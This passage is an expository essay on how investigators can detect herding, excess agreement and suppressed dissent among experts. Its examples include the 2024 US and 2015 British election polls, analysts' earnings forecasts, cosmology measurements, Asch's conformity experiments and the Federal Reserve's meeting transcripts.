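An investigator with data on everyone's estimates and evidence can measure the number that multiplies *z̄*, but not *b* and *c* separately. That number is 1 if *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0, and also if *b* is 0 and *c* is 1. A group whose members give one another's conclusions a weight of 0.5 would produce the same data as a group whose members ignore conclusions and exchange evidence. Manski adds that members may also be alike because they had similar characteristics from the start or work in the same surroundings, which makes the problem harder.

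Knowing who talks to whom sometimes helps an investigator separate *b* from *c*. If I learn only from my immediate colleagues, evidence that reaches their other colleagues can affect me only through them. Yann Bramoullé, Habiba Djebbari and Bernard Fortin (2009) worked out when this makes the separation possible. It requires that people did not choose their colleagues for reasons that also affect their opinions, which is hard to satisfy in a field where people seek out those they agree with.

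In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas (2011) showed how serious that condition is. They begin with the question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? A child might say yes because the friend's example inspires him, because a shared love of danger made them friends (homophily, the tendency of similar people to become connected), or because the bridge is collapsing with both of them on it.

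Shalizi and Thomas showed that knowing who acted first may not be enough to tell whether one person influenced another. Suppose two researchers become friends because both are inclined to worry about new technology, and nobody has measured this inclination. The first publishes an alarming forecast this year and the second publishes one next year. The first forecast would help to predict the second even if the second researcher had never read it. Controlling for everything on their CVs would not remove the problem, because a CV doesn't record the inclination they share.

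Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009) studied how a mobile service spread among 27 million users of an instant-messaging network. People whose friends had adopted the service were much more likely to adopt it. When the researchers compared users who had been equally likely to adopt, judging by their characteristics and earlier behaviour, more than half of the apparent influence disappeared. Standard methods had overestimated influence by 300% to 700%. The corrected estimates could still be too high, because the researchers could match users only on recorded data.

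### When copying is reasonable

Evidence that people copied one another does not show that anyone was wrong to copy, because copying can make each person more accurate while making the group less accurate. Suppose a specialist is right 90% of the time and each of twenty-one generalists is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. Any one generalist does better to adopt the specialist's answer, even when her own signal points the other way. If all of them do so, the group is right 90% of the time, but the information in their own signals is lost. A majority vote based on those signals would have been right about 97% of the time.

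An investigator who finds copying still has to ask who was copied and what the copiers knew about that person's record. Following a specialist with a good record is quite different from following whoever published first, although both can leave identical citations. Finding no copying would not be reassuring either, because, judging by the urn experiments, people who never follow anyone are probably ignoring useful evidence.

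## Evidence of more agreement than independent judgement would produce

Even when nobody can trace who copied whom, an observer can look for excess agreement, meaning less spread among opinions than a stated model of independent judgement predicts. Opinion polls suit this test better than most expert opinions because sampling theory gives a first estimate of how much honest polls should differ. The 2024 US presidential election is an especially useful case because critics were already accusing pollsters of herding before the result was known.

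### The charge against the 2024 polls

On 1 November 2024, four days before the election, the forecaster Nate Silver accused pollsters of herding in the seven swing states. According to *PollWatch 2024, Part XIV* (2024), 193 of the 249 polls he examined had Kamala Harris and Donald Trump within 2.5 percentage points of each other. Silver expected only 55% of the polls to be that close, even if every state were exactly tied, and put the odds of so many close results at 1 in 9.5 trillion (quoted in Hot Air's *Nate Silver*, 2024). In Wisconsin, 33 of 36 polls were that close, and he put the odds of that at 1 in 2.8 million.

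Silver also suggested why pollsters might publish near-ties in close states. A near-tie matches the other polls and doesn't name a winner, so critics have little to attack whoever wins. The British firm Redfield & Wilton had just published polls of all seven states in which each candidate had 47% or 48%. Pollsters can produce such results without inventing data. After seeing an odd result, they might change their assumption about women's share of voters from 52% to 54%, or they might not publish the poll at all.

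The 55% can be approximated using a random sample of 800 people, the median size of these polls, in a state where each candidate has 49% and others have 2%. If each respondent scores +1 for Harris, −1 for Trump and 0 for anyone else, the poll's margin is the average score. The variance of one score is 0.98, so the standard deviation of the margin is √(0.98/800), or 3.5 percentage points. A result within 2.5 points of a tie is within 0.71 standard deviations, so about 52% of random samples will land there. Silver used each poll's actual size to reach 55%. His figure was about 40% for the smallest sample, 400 people, and almost 95% for the largest, 5,686 people.

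Silver's assumption of an exact tie favored the pollsters, because even fewer polls should show a margin near zero in a state where one candidate is ahead. His other two assumptions were less safe. He treated the 249 polls as independent, although firms such as Redfield & Wilton polled several states using the same methods. He also treated each poll as a simple random sample, which almost no election poll is.

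### How weighting narrows the results

Pollsters adjust their raw samples before publishing. If a sample contains too many people who voted for Trump in 2020, a pollster who weights by past vote will count each of them as slightly less than one person. This corrects a chance imbalance that would have shifted the result, so weighted polls vary less than simple random samples even if no pollster has looked at another's work.

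Wang (2024), in *Herding, or judgment?*, simulated 10,000 polls to show how weighting narrows their spread. The simulated electorate is 45% Democratic-leaning, 45% Republican-leaning and 10% independent, and the three groups vote for the Democrat with probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, respectively. Weighting each sample to the groups' known sizes leaves only the chance variation within each group. With 800 respondents, this would cut the standard deviation of the margin from 3.5 points to about 2.3, and 72% of polls in a tied race would come within 2.5 points of a tie.

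The economist Justin Wolfers applied the same reasoning to Silver's count. He calculated that if two thirds of pollsters weighted by how people said they had voted last time, about 77% of polls should land within 2.5 points without any herding. The observed share was 77.5%. Wolfers's figure can be reproduced by assuming that 95% of each candidate's 2020 voters stay with the same party. Weighting by past vote then reduces the standard deviation to about 1.5 points, which puts roughly 90% of the weighted polls in the range. Combining these with the remaining third of polls, 52% of which land in the range, gives 77% overall.

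Silver's enormous odds came almost entirely from the assumed chance that a single poll would land in the range:

| Chance that one poll lands within 2.5 points | Polls expected in the range, out of 249 | Chance of 193 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 55% (Silver) | 137 | 1 in 9.5 trillion |
| 65% | 162 | About 1 in 78,000 |
| 70% | 174 | About 1 in 200 |
| 77% (Wolfers) | 192 | About 45% |

Odds of trillions to one ruled out Silver's model of honest polling, but they did not measure how likely herding was. Wolfers's reply also leaves the question open, since it shows only that honest pollsters could have produced the agreement. Political Wire's *There Should Be a Broader Range of Poll Results* (2024) quotes two other analysts, Josh Clinton and John Lapinski, who suggested before the vote that pollsters might have been making similar adjustments, or that some might have been looking at others' results.

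Anyone who knew which polls were weighted by past vote could have tested the two explanations against each other before election day. On Wolfers's account, those polls should bunch tightly and the rest should vary by about 3.5 points. If pollsters of both kinds were copying the consensus, the other polls should bunch as well. The comparison would need care because firms that ignore past vote may still weight by party or use a voter register, which also narrows the spread of their results.

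### What the pollsters' own task force found

In October 2025, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, published a fuller investigation, *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls*, by Pasek, Mercer and colleagues. It confirmed that the agreement was unusual. In swing states with at least five presidential polls in the last two weeks before the election, the standard deviation of the margins averaged 2.3 points, compared with 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016. This comparison uses earlier elections as the baseline instead of assuming random sampling, so an observer could have made it before the vote. However, it assumes that pollsters were not already herding in those years, and it doesn't explain what changed.

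The task force then used timing to test for copying. A pollster can copy only results that are already public, so a copied estimate should lie closer to earlier polls than to later ones. For each poll, Pasek and colleagues measured the distance to the average of other polls of the same contest from the previous seven days, and to the average from the following seven. Across all the polls, the two distances did not differ significantly, but one firm's results were significantly closer to the earlier polls. Allowing for house effects (a firm's habitual lean towards one party) did not change the findings.

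A single failure is weak evidence against a firm. If twenty honest firms take such a test at the usual 5% significance level, on average one will fail. A firm may also fail because it publishes slowly. Interviews that ended a week before release reflect public opinion at the time of the earlier polls, so if opinion is moving, the results will resemble those polls without any copying.

A herding firm can also easily produce honest-looking results when opinion is stable, as it largely was in 2024. A pollster whose own samples vary by 3.5 points might publish the midpoint between her result and the average of the last ten polls. If opinion doesn't change and the other pollsters are honest, her figures will on average be about 1.5 points from the earlier average and 1.7 points from the later one. She would have to publish roughly a hundred polls before a difference that small could be distinguished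 from chance. The task force had far more polls when it pooled the firms, so its test was better at detecting widespread herding than at clearing any particular firm. But if the later pollsters copy the same early results, her figures will be close to theirs too, and the difference will shrink further.

A third piece of evidence came from the raw data for 59 samples that polling organisations had shared with the task force. Pasek and colleagues reweighted the samples uniformly, ignoring each firm's own choices. Before any weighting, the standard deviation of the polls' errors was about 7.5 points. Giving every sample the same demographic make-up reduced it to 5.2, and also matching the 2020 vote reduced it to 4.1. With the firms' own weights it was 4.8. The set of samples differs slightly from one figure to another. If firms had chosen their weights to agree with one another, their published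 results should have been less spread out than those weighted uniformly by demographics and 2020 vote, but they were slightly more spread out.

Unlike the timing test, the reweighting experiment used the election result, because Pasek and colleagues calculated the spread from the polls' errors. They had to subtract the result to combine polls from different contests. Within a single state, subtracting the same result from every poll does not change the spread, so someone with enough raw data could repeat the experiment there before the vote.

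The shared data probably left out the polls most likely to show herding. Firms volunteered their files, and a firm that had adjusted its results to match other firms' polls would have had good reason not to share them. The files also wouldn't include polls that a firm had withheld because the results looked strange.

Pasek and colleagues concluded that similar methods, not herding, were the main reason for the close agreement. The task force had sixteen members, several of whom worked for polling firms or for news organisations that run polls, including CBS News and the *New York Times*. They had an interest in clearing their profession, but they also promised to publish their code and the data on individual polls so others could check the results.

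The members were also reporting after a year in which the polls were fairly accurate. The average error on the margin was 3.3 points across all contests, down from 5.3 in 2020, and the state presidential polls were the most accurate since 1944. This accuracy could not have affected the timing test or the comparison of spreads, since neither uses the election result, but it may have made the members less inclined to look for further signs of herding. It is not evidence that pollsters worked independently, because a pollster who moves an unusual result towards an accurate average will usually make it more accurate.

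Even so, the polls underestimated Republicans for the third presidential election in a row, by 2.7 points on average. Most pollsters had assumed that the electorate would be distributed much as it was in 2020, but turnout rose in counties that had supported Trump and fell in those that had supported Joe Biden. Pollsters who rely on the same past election can all make this mistake without consulting one another, and their agreement then counts as fewer independent opinions than there are pollsters.

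Polls that agreed on the overall margin disagreed widely about particular groups. Some had Harris winning Hispanic voters by 25 points and others had her behind. Estimates for young adults, white graduates and independents varied by 15 to 20 points. A pollster who wanted to match the consensus would have cared mostly about the overall margin, which is what newspapers report. But weighting by the total past vote also stabilises the overall margin more than the results for small groups, so the pattern is consistent with either herding or weighting.

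### The British polls of 2015

On average, the final polls before Britain's general election in May 2015 put the Conservatives and Labour at 34% each. All nine members of the British Polling Council, the industry's association, had the two parties within one point of each other. The Conservatives won by 6.6 points. The council and another industry body announced an independent inquiry into the polls just over twelve hours after voting ended.

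*Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls* (Sturgis, Baker and colleagues, 2016) concluded that the polls were wrong mainly because their samples were unrepresentative, with too many Labour supporters and too few Conservatives. The inquiry's later journal article, *An assessment of the causes of the errors*, adds that none of the pollsters' 95% intervals contained the true Conservative lead, so chance in sampling could not explain the miss. This kind of bias moves every poll in the same direction without bringing the polls closer together, so a group of polls can pass any test of its spread and still be badly wrong.

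The inquiry treated the close agreement as a separate question. It used the word "herding" broadly, to include unconscious choices and even habits that reduce variation without any attention to other pollsters, such as a firm withholding a result that is out of line with its own earlier ones. Sturgis and colleagues distinguished three figures a pollster might move towards: her own past results, the average of recent polls, or a tie. Moving towards an average cannot by itself explain why the average was wrong, but moving towards a tie could explain both the agreement and the error. Movement towards a tie would be hard to detect with a timing test, because a pollster who always reports a tie is not following the latest polls.

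Another analyst, Matt Singh, had compared the polls with simple random samples and found no sign of herding. Sturgis and colleagues rejected that comparison because British pollsters weighted by past vote or party loyalty, which could substantially reduce the variation between polls. The same problem later undermined Silver's calculation. Analysts using this faulty baseline can therefore find no herding in one election and herding in another.

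The inquiry asked how the variation between polls changed during the campaign. Most firms had used larger samples for their final polls, so some narrowing was likely anyway. After allowing for this, Sturgis and colleagues estimated that the variance in the Conservative lead had fallen by half between the early campaign and the day before the vote. But there were so few polls that this could easily have been chance. If there were no real trend, a change at least this large would occur 27% of the time (p = 0.27).

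Five polling firms changed their methods during the campaign, which might have produced the agreement. To test this, Sturgis and colleagues applied each firm's early method to its final data and found that the changes explained only a small part of the narrowing. The changes also moved the results slightly towards the true Conservative lead, so they could have been honest improvements.

The second test resembled AAPOR's reweighting experiment but had the opposite result. Sturgis and colleagues weighted every final sample to the same figures for age, sex, region and past vote. The results spread out, from a Labour lead of four points to a Conservative lead of two. We would expect this if each firm had chosen the adjustments that kept it near the consensus. But a firm may also have chosen its weights to suit the way it recruited people, and a uniform method would then add errors that the firm's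 own weights had removed. Most of these choices also dated from before the campaign, so they could not explain why the polls converged during it.

A difference between telephone and online polls also disappeared. During the campaign, telephone polls gave the Conservatives an average lead of about two points, while online polls had Labour slightly ahead. In the final polls, the average lead was the same for both. Sturgis and colleagues noted that herding might explain this, but that there is no strong reason for such a difference to remain constant. They found no convergence in the shares of individual parties, which counts somewhat against herding. Pollsters could still have herded on the lead, which reporters focus on, because a pollster can keep the lead near zero by reporting 33% each or 35% each.

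Sturgis and colleagues concluded that herding "may have contributed" to the agreement, but they could not determine its exact cause and thought deliberate collusion unlikely. The British inquiry, which followed a polling failure, did not rule out herding, while the American task force, which followed a success, found no evidence of it. This difference could reflect knowledge of the outcome, but it could also reflect the evidence, since uniform weighting increased the spread in one case and reduced it in the other. Two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right. The failure did affect which elections people examined, because the British inquiry would not have existed without it.

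The inquiry recommended that pollsters register each poll before starting the interviews, with its intended sample size, dates and weighting targets. Investigators could then see whether a firm had withheld a poll, kept interviewing until the result looked normal, or changed its weights after seeing the data. This would help identify herding whether or not the polls turned out to be right, with less reliance on a statistical model of how much they should vary.

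### Analysts whose forecasts can be checked

Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings, and the companies soon report the actual figures. *Who Herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) uses the errors in past forecasts to test whether analysts publish what they believe. The test doesn't depend on how closely the forecasts agree.

Suppose that other analysts' forecasts of a company's earnings average $2.00 per share (the consensus), and that all of an analyst's evidence, including what she has learned from the others, points to $2.20. If she publishes $2.20, actual earnings are as likely to come in above her forecast as below it. If she publishes $2.10 to stay near the others, earnings will come in above her forecast more than half the time. If she publishes $2.30 to stand out, they will come in below it more than half the time. One can therefore take many forecasts that differ from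 the consensus and count how often they overshoot, meaning that the forecast is either above both the consensus and actual earnings or below both. A rate below 50% indicates herding, and a rate above 50% indicates exaggeration.

The test allows for common evidence. Analysts who read the same company report may publish nearly identical forecasts, but if each publishes her honest estimate, about half the forecasts will still miss actual earnings in the direction away from the consensus. The test also allows for shocks that surprise everyone. If earnings across an industry are unexpectedly good, forecasts above the consensus might turn out too high only 40% of the time, while forecasts below it turn out too low 60% of the time. The average of the two rates is still 50%.

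Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus. A concern for reputation may have pushed them apart, as in the models where a lone correct expert is especially valuable. Someone who looked only at how tightly their forecasts clustered could have wrongly concluded that they were herding.

*Do Macroforecasters Herd?* (Clements, 2018), a study of people who forecast the whole economy, showed that random noise can mislead tests of this kind. Suppose an economist has no information that the others lack, but a spreadsheet error makes her forecast differ from theirs. If the error puts her above the consensus, the true figure will usually be lower than her forecast, and if it puts her below, the true figure will usually be higher. Her error will therefore look like exaggeration in the overshoot count.

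Random errors can also hide herding. Suppose a forecaster moves halfway from her honest estimate to the consensus, and her figures also contain normally distributed random errors. If the standard deviation of those errors is half that of the gap between her honest estimate and the consensus, the two effects cancel, and her forecasts overshoot the outcome, in the direction away from the consensus, exactly 50% of the time. An investigator would then find no bias, even though she had moved halfway to the consensus.

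The earnings test needs many outcomes, so nobody can apply it to a single forecast about the distant future. A researcher could apply it to the same people's short-term forecasts and see whether they tended to shift those forecasts towards the consensus. To extend the result to the long-term forecast, the researcher would have to assume that the forecasters treated both the same way.

### Traders whose private evidence nobody sees

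Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had studied herding among finance professionals in the laboratory. In *Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2014), they tried to measure it in a real market, using trades in the shares of one company, Ashland Inc., during 1995. They did not need to know whether the traders turned out to be right. Because nobody had recorded what each trader privately knew, however, they needed a detailed model of how traders with private evidence would behave.

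In the model, news about the company's value arrives on some days but not others. On a day with news, some traders receive private signals of varying quality, while others trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. The dealer who sets the price doesn't know whether there has been any news. An informed trader therefore learns more from a run of purchases than the dealer does, because the dealer thinks the buyers may all be trading for unrelated reasons. The informed trader may come to value the shares above the dealer's price even though her own signal was bad, and if she then buys, she is herding.

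Runs of purchases and sales matter in this model because herding makes later trades depend on earlier ones. Cipriani and Guarino chose the values for the frequency of news, the share of informed traders and the quality of their signals that best fitted the actual sequence of trades. They then used these values to calculate how often traders would go against their own signals. On an average day with news, 2% of informed traders herded by buying and 4% by selling. The share who herded by buying exceeded 10% on 7% of days with news, and the share who herded by selling did so on 11%.

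These estimates are only as believable as the model's account of why people trade. If a fund splits one large purchase into twenty small ones, a single investor who is following nobody produces a run of purchases. The model treats each trade as a different person's decision, so it could mistake the run for the decisions of twenty investors. The method would be harder to apply to expert opinion, because experts make far fewer public judgements than traders make trades, and their motives are more varied.

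### Measurements with stated errors

Physicists usually publish each measurement with an error bar, an estimate of how far the measurement is likely to be from the true value. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, about 68% of measurements should lie within one error bar of the true value. Experts who give a single probability for a future event, including those who estimate the risk from AI, rarely include a comparable estimate of their own error.

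In *On the measurement of cosmological parameters*, Croft and Dailey (2011) collected 637 measurements of twelve quantities that describe the universe, published between 1990 and 2010, and compared them with results from WMAP, a satellite that mapped the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Of these, 28 were published since 2003 and measured the cosmological constant, which describes how much dark energy there is. If their errors were independent and of the stated size, about nine of the 28 should have been more than one error bar from the true value. Only two were, and the chance of so few under those assumptions is about 1 in 450.

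Croft and Dailey suggested two explanations. Researchers might have stopped looking for mistakes once their results matched what they expected, a form of confirmation bias, or they might have made their error bars too large. Supernova studies give the second explanation some support. They often included a separate allowance for flaws in the method, and when Croft and Dailey left it out, the results looked less suspiciously accurate.

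A third possibility is that the measurements were not independent. Some of the papers in the collection combined earlier measurements without adding new ones. Two teams that use much of the same data will get similar answers, even if neither team's answer influences the other's.

Published values of several quantities moved closer together soon after WMAP's first results appeared in 2003. Before then, estimates of the clumpiness of matter in the universe based on galaxy clusters were spread fairly evenly around the value that WMAP later supported. Afterwards, values below about 0.8 stopped appearing. Researchers may have become reluctant to publish low values, but they could also have used the new data to correct their methods.

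For each group of measurements, Croft and Dailey averaged the distances from the accepted value, in units of the error bar, and treated an average of 1 as normal. For a bell curve, the average is about 0.8, so a group whose error bars were accurate would look slightly too accurate by their standard. Correcting this doesn't affect the count of two measurements out of 28, but it makes some of the smaller discrepancies disappear.

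Measurements from before 2000 had the opposite problem, with an average distance of about two error bars. Estimates of the universe's rate of expansion formed two camps, one near 50 and one near 100 in the usual units, while the value accepted by 2011 was about 70. The two camps' error bars mostly did not overlap. A test of the overall spread would have found too much disagreement, even if researchers within each camp were following one another. Anyone looking for herding therefore has to decide which people belong to the same group before measuring how closely they agree.

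Croft and Dailey took WMAP's values as correct, which is close to knowing the outcome. The same error bars also imply how far apart the measurements should be, and anyone can check this without knowing the true values. Croft and Dailey recommended wider use of blind analysis, in which researchers settle their methods before seeing the final number, so that they cannot adjust it to match someone else's.

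### When unanimity should lower confidence

One more person agreeing with a claim may be a reason to believe it less, if close agreement can be a sign that something has gone wrong. In *Too Good to Be True*, Gunn and others (2016) worked out when this happens, using examples such as witnesses who all pick the same suspect from a police line-up. They mention an old rule of the Sanhedrin, the court whose junior judges voted first, that a defendant should go free if every judge voted to convict.

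The 70% example, in which the project is as likely to succeed as to fail, can show how this works. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the organiser invited only people who already favoured the project. Alternatively, suppose there is a 1% chance that they all relied on one report that is right 70% of the time. The probability that the project will succeed, after everyone has said yes, is then:

| Number of people, all saying yes | Certainly independent | 1% chance of selection | 1% chance of one shared report |
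|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 99% | 93% | 97% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 79% | 92% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 52% | 72% |

The first few agreements raise confidence in the project, because independent people often agree and the group is unlikely to have been selected for its opinion. But twenty independent people would all say yes less than once in a thousand times, even if the project were sure to succeed. After twenty agreements, selection is the likelier explanation despite its low starting probability, and the answers of a group selected for its opinion are not evidence about the project. If the alternative to independence is a shared report instead, confidence falls towards 70%, since everyone's answer reflects the evidence in that report.

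In this simple model, neither selection nor the shared report can produce nine yeses and one no, so ten people who answer that way must be independent. The probability of success is then 99.9%, compared with 79% if all ten had said yes. Real groups rarely fit this model. An organiser who wants a favourable answer may invite one known critic to make the panel look balanced, and people who have read the same report can interpret it differently. In those cases, a dissenter would be much less reassuring.

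How far confidence falls also depends on how likely the person calculating it thought selection was beforehand. If she puts it at 0.1% instead of 1%, ten unanimous answers leave her 97% confident instead of 79%. A similar change of assumption raised Silver's 1 in 9.5 trillion to roughly an even chance. No test for excess agreement is more reliable than its model of how independent people would have answered, and she can't tell from ten identical answers which model is right.

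## Evidence that dissent was held back

Some people who agree in public may privately disagree. In groups that failed, evidence of this often comes from memoirs that people wrote once they knew the outcome, such as Schlesinger's account of his own self-censorship. But an investigator can also compare what people say in public and in private while the question is still open. Any disagreement that appears only in private is suppressed dissent, and she can measure it without knowing who is right.

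### Public and private answers in Asch's experiments

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a reference line. Each student sat with six to eight others who secretly worked for Asch. In some rounds, they all gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's 123 students answered wrongly in 36.8% of these rounds. Students who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake.

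In another version, the student heard the others' answers but wrote down his own, and errors fell from 37% to about 12.5%. The drop of roughly 24 percentage points seems to have come from students who could see the right answer but would not say it in front of the group. Some errors remained even when the group could not hear the answer, so some students had probably begun to distrust their own eyes. An anonymous survey would reveal the dissent of the students who kept quiet, but not the influence on those who doubted themselves, because their private answers matched their public ones.

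The public result has replicated fairly well. Franzen and Mader cite a review of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25%. In their own experiment, with 210 people at the University of Bern and five confederates in each group, the rate was 33%. It fell to 25% among people paid for correct answers.

Paying people for accuracy can make them conform more when the task is hard. In an earlier experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues, with 90 people, a reward for accuracy halved conformity on an easy task, to 15%, but increased it on a hard one. This makes sense if people who badly want to be right but aren't sure of the answer treat others' answers as information. Experts making a difficult forecast are more like the people given the hard task.

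People also conform on matters of opinion. When Franzen and Mader asked their participants political questions, such as whether the Swiss government should have more power, they found a conformity rate of 38%. In an older study by Richard Crutchfield, 19% of people who answered alone agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of those who first saw others agree. Crutchfield's participants answered anonymously, so fear of being identified cannot easily explain the difference.

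A change of opinion after a real discussion is harder to interpret. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, had people discuss a local political issue face to face for 30 to 45 minutes, and 38% changed their opinion, compared with 8% after reading information that contradicted their view. But the discussion may also have contained better arguments than the reading, and with 58 participants the comparison is rough.

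### Preference falsification

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. He argues that a person deciding what to say considers how her words might affect the group's decision, how others will treat her, and how uncomfortable it is to say something she doesn't believe. In a large group one voice rarely changes the decision, so the reaction of others can easily matter most.

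Preference falsification differs from an information cascade. Someone in a cascade who follows the crowd to restaurant A believes, all things considered, that A is better and would say so in private, while someone who falsifies her preference goes to A believing that B is better. Asking people privately which restaurant is better will therefore expose falsification but not a cascade. To detect a cascade, the investigator has to ask what each person knew before she saw the others choose.

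Kuran used an example in a 1991 article to explain why almost nobody foresaw the revolutions in Eastern Europe. Ten people live under a government, and each will oppose it openly once a certain percentage of the population does. Their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The first person speaks out, which makes 10%, and nobody joins her because the next two people need 20%. If the second person's threshold falls from 20 to 10, she joins, which brings in the third person, then the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten openly oppose the government. An observer who counted open critics just before the change would have found only one and had no warning that eight more would join.

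People in such a group can also misjudge what their peers think, an error psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Each person keeps quiet, takes the others' silence for agreement and concludes that few share her view. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found this among young married men in Riyadh. In private, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many of the other men in the room agreed. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure. Of these, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest, so the mistaken belief about their peers had kept some of the men from signing up.

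### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, offers something close to a natural experiment. It has 19 members when full: seven governors in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional Federal Reserve banks. All of them join the discussion, but only twelve vote at a time. The members first discuss the economy, then respond to a policy the chair proposes, and then the twelve vote.

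Votes on the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) understate disagreement among its members. *GPT Deciphering Fedspeak* (2024), a study of the committee's transcripts, says that members customarily dissent only if they feel very strongly that the decision is wrong. For *The FOMC* (2005), Meade read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and coded whether each member agreed with the interest rate proposed by Alan Greenspan, then the chair. By her corrected figures, voting members voiced disagreement 11.8% of the time (the original article said 28%) but formally dissented only 7.5% of the time. Non-voting members disagreed 19.3% of the time, but they were all regional presidents, so the higher rate may reflect who they were more than the fact that they didn't have to vote.

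The gap is wider over a longer period. In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) examined 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008 and found that 22% of members' stated recommendations differed from the decision, while only 7% of votes were dissents. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026) builds an index of disagreement that does not reach the vote, and reports a correlation of only 0.23 between this index and formal dissents. Inferring much from the votes alone is therefore risky. Lacker (2024) argued that scarce dissenting votes and increasingly similar public statements were together strong evidence that policymakers' views had become less diverse. But members may hold back in their public statements too.

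Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993 most of them learned that typed transcripts had survived. Under pressure from Congress, the committee soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and it later extended the policy to new ones. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought the discussion was private with what they said when they expected the public to read it.

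Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, made this comparison and found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan. In an earlier version of the paper, Meade and Stasavage (2004) reported the effect both for interest rates and for the "bias", the committee's indication of where rates might go next. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, give counts for voting members from Meade's data:

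| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions recorded | 325 | 320 |
| Voiced disagreements | 48 | 27 |
| – by governors | 17 | 5 |
| – by regional presidents | 31 | 22 |
| Voiced disagreement, then voted with the chair | 27 | 16 |
| Formal dissents | 35 | 13 |

After publication, voiced disagreement with the chair fell from 14.8% of opinions to 8.4%. If the opinions were independent, chance would produce a change this large about once in 80 cases, but the same people spoke at meeting after meeting, so the evidence is weaker than that. Among members who did voice disagreement, the share who then voted with the chair hardly changed (56% before, 59% after). Publication seems to have had more effect on whether members spoke against the chair than on whether they voted as they had spoken.

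There may also have been less to disagree about after 1993. Swank and colleagues doubt this, because the committee changed its interest rate ten times in the later period and five times in the earlier one. They suggest instead that the real debate moved to informal conversations before the meetings. Greenspan had warned Congress that this would happen, and Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996, wrote that Greenspan visited governors beforehand to explain his views. The regional presidents did not take part in these talks, which fits the much steeper fall in disagreement among governors. But Meyer joined after the change and could not say whether such visits had been rarer before it.

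Governors continued to dissent rarely. Calomiris (2020) reports that regional presidents cast 72 of the 76 dissenting votes between 1994 and 2013, whereas from 1957 to 1993 governors had dissented more often than presidents, 204 times to 169. Calomiris argues that members now settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. If so, the transcripts make it look as if members suppressed more dissent than they did, since governors may have told the chair what they thought in his office.

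### Conformity and better preparation

In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) tried to separate the effect of publication from the effects of other changes in the 1990s. They reasoned that new members had more to gain or lose from their reputations than veterans. If reputation mattered, publication should have changed the behaviour of new members more, while changes in the economy should have affected everyone at the same meeting. They followed the 19 members who were serving when the news broke, using data from 1989 to 1997.

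To measure conformity, they used an algorithm that sorts the words in the transcripts into 40 topics. They identified the topics members tended to raise when Meade had coded them as disagreeing with Greenspan, and used these to estimate each member's chance of not dissenting at each meeting. They also counted statements, questions and numbers.

In the policy discussion, new members made 34% fewer statements and asked 52% fewer questions, relative to colleagues with twenty more years in the Federal Reserve. Their estimated chance of not dissenting rose by 3.5%. But they used 78% more numbers in that discussion and 48% more in the earlier one about the economy, where they also covered a wider range of topics. Hansen and colleagues interpret the greater use of numbers and the wider range of topics as signs that new members prepared more thoroughly once outsiders could judge them.

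There is stronger evidence that new members withdrew from the debate than that they hid disagreement. The estimated chance of dissenting did not change significantly for members as a whole. When Hansen and colleagues applied their comparison to Meade's hand-coded disagreements instead, the difference between new members and veterans was in the same direction but also not significant.

Hansen and colleagues also compared the gain from preparation with the loss from conformity by measuring how well each member's topics predicted what colleagues talked about later. New members became more influential on this measure, and the researchers conclude that the gain was at least as large as the loss. Some of the measured increase in influence could be spurious, because topics carry over from one meeting to the next, so a member who echoes her colleagues today will seem to have predicted what they say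 next time. This explanation is less convincing for the influence new members gained within a single meeting, because their topics in the opening discussion had become less like their colleagues'.

Iaryczower and colleagues compared governors with presidents instead of new members with veterans. Disagreement with the chair fell by about 10 percentage points among governors, from 29%, and by about 4 among presidents. They then used a model to estimate strategic conformity, meaning agreement for the sake of reputation rather than because of similar information. It was close to zero before 1993, then rose among governors and fell among presidents.

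They nevertheless estimate that publication improved members' recommendations overall, because members who wanted to look competent and unbiased suppressed their habitual leanings towards high or low rates. This estimate is less certain than the finding that disagreement fell, because the model judges recommendations against a state of the economy that is itself inferred from members' recommendations. It does show how a committee could make better decisions even with less open dissent.

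### Asking people privately

Few groups have transcripts from before and after such a surprise, so an investigator will usually need a survey. The simplest design varies only whether people give their names. Suppose an organisation asks 400 employees whether they disagree with its main forecast, with a randomly chosen half answering on named forms and the rest anonymously. If 30% disagree on the named forms and 45% on the anonymous ones, the estimate of suppressed dissent is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points. The estimate will be too low if people don't trust the promise of anonymity. Their distrust may be justified in a small team, where a job title and a year of joining can identify someone.

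A list experiment protects people even from the investigator. It works like this:

1. One random half of the respondents sees four harmless statements and reports only how many they agree with.
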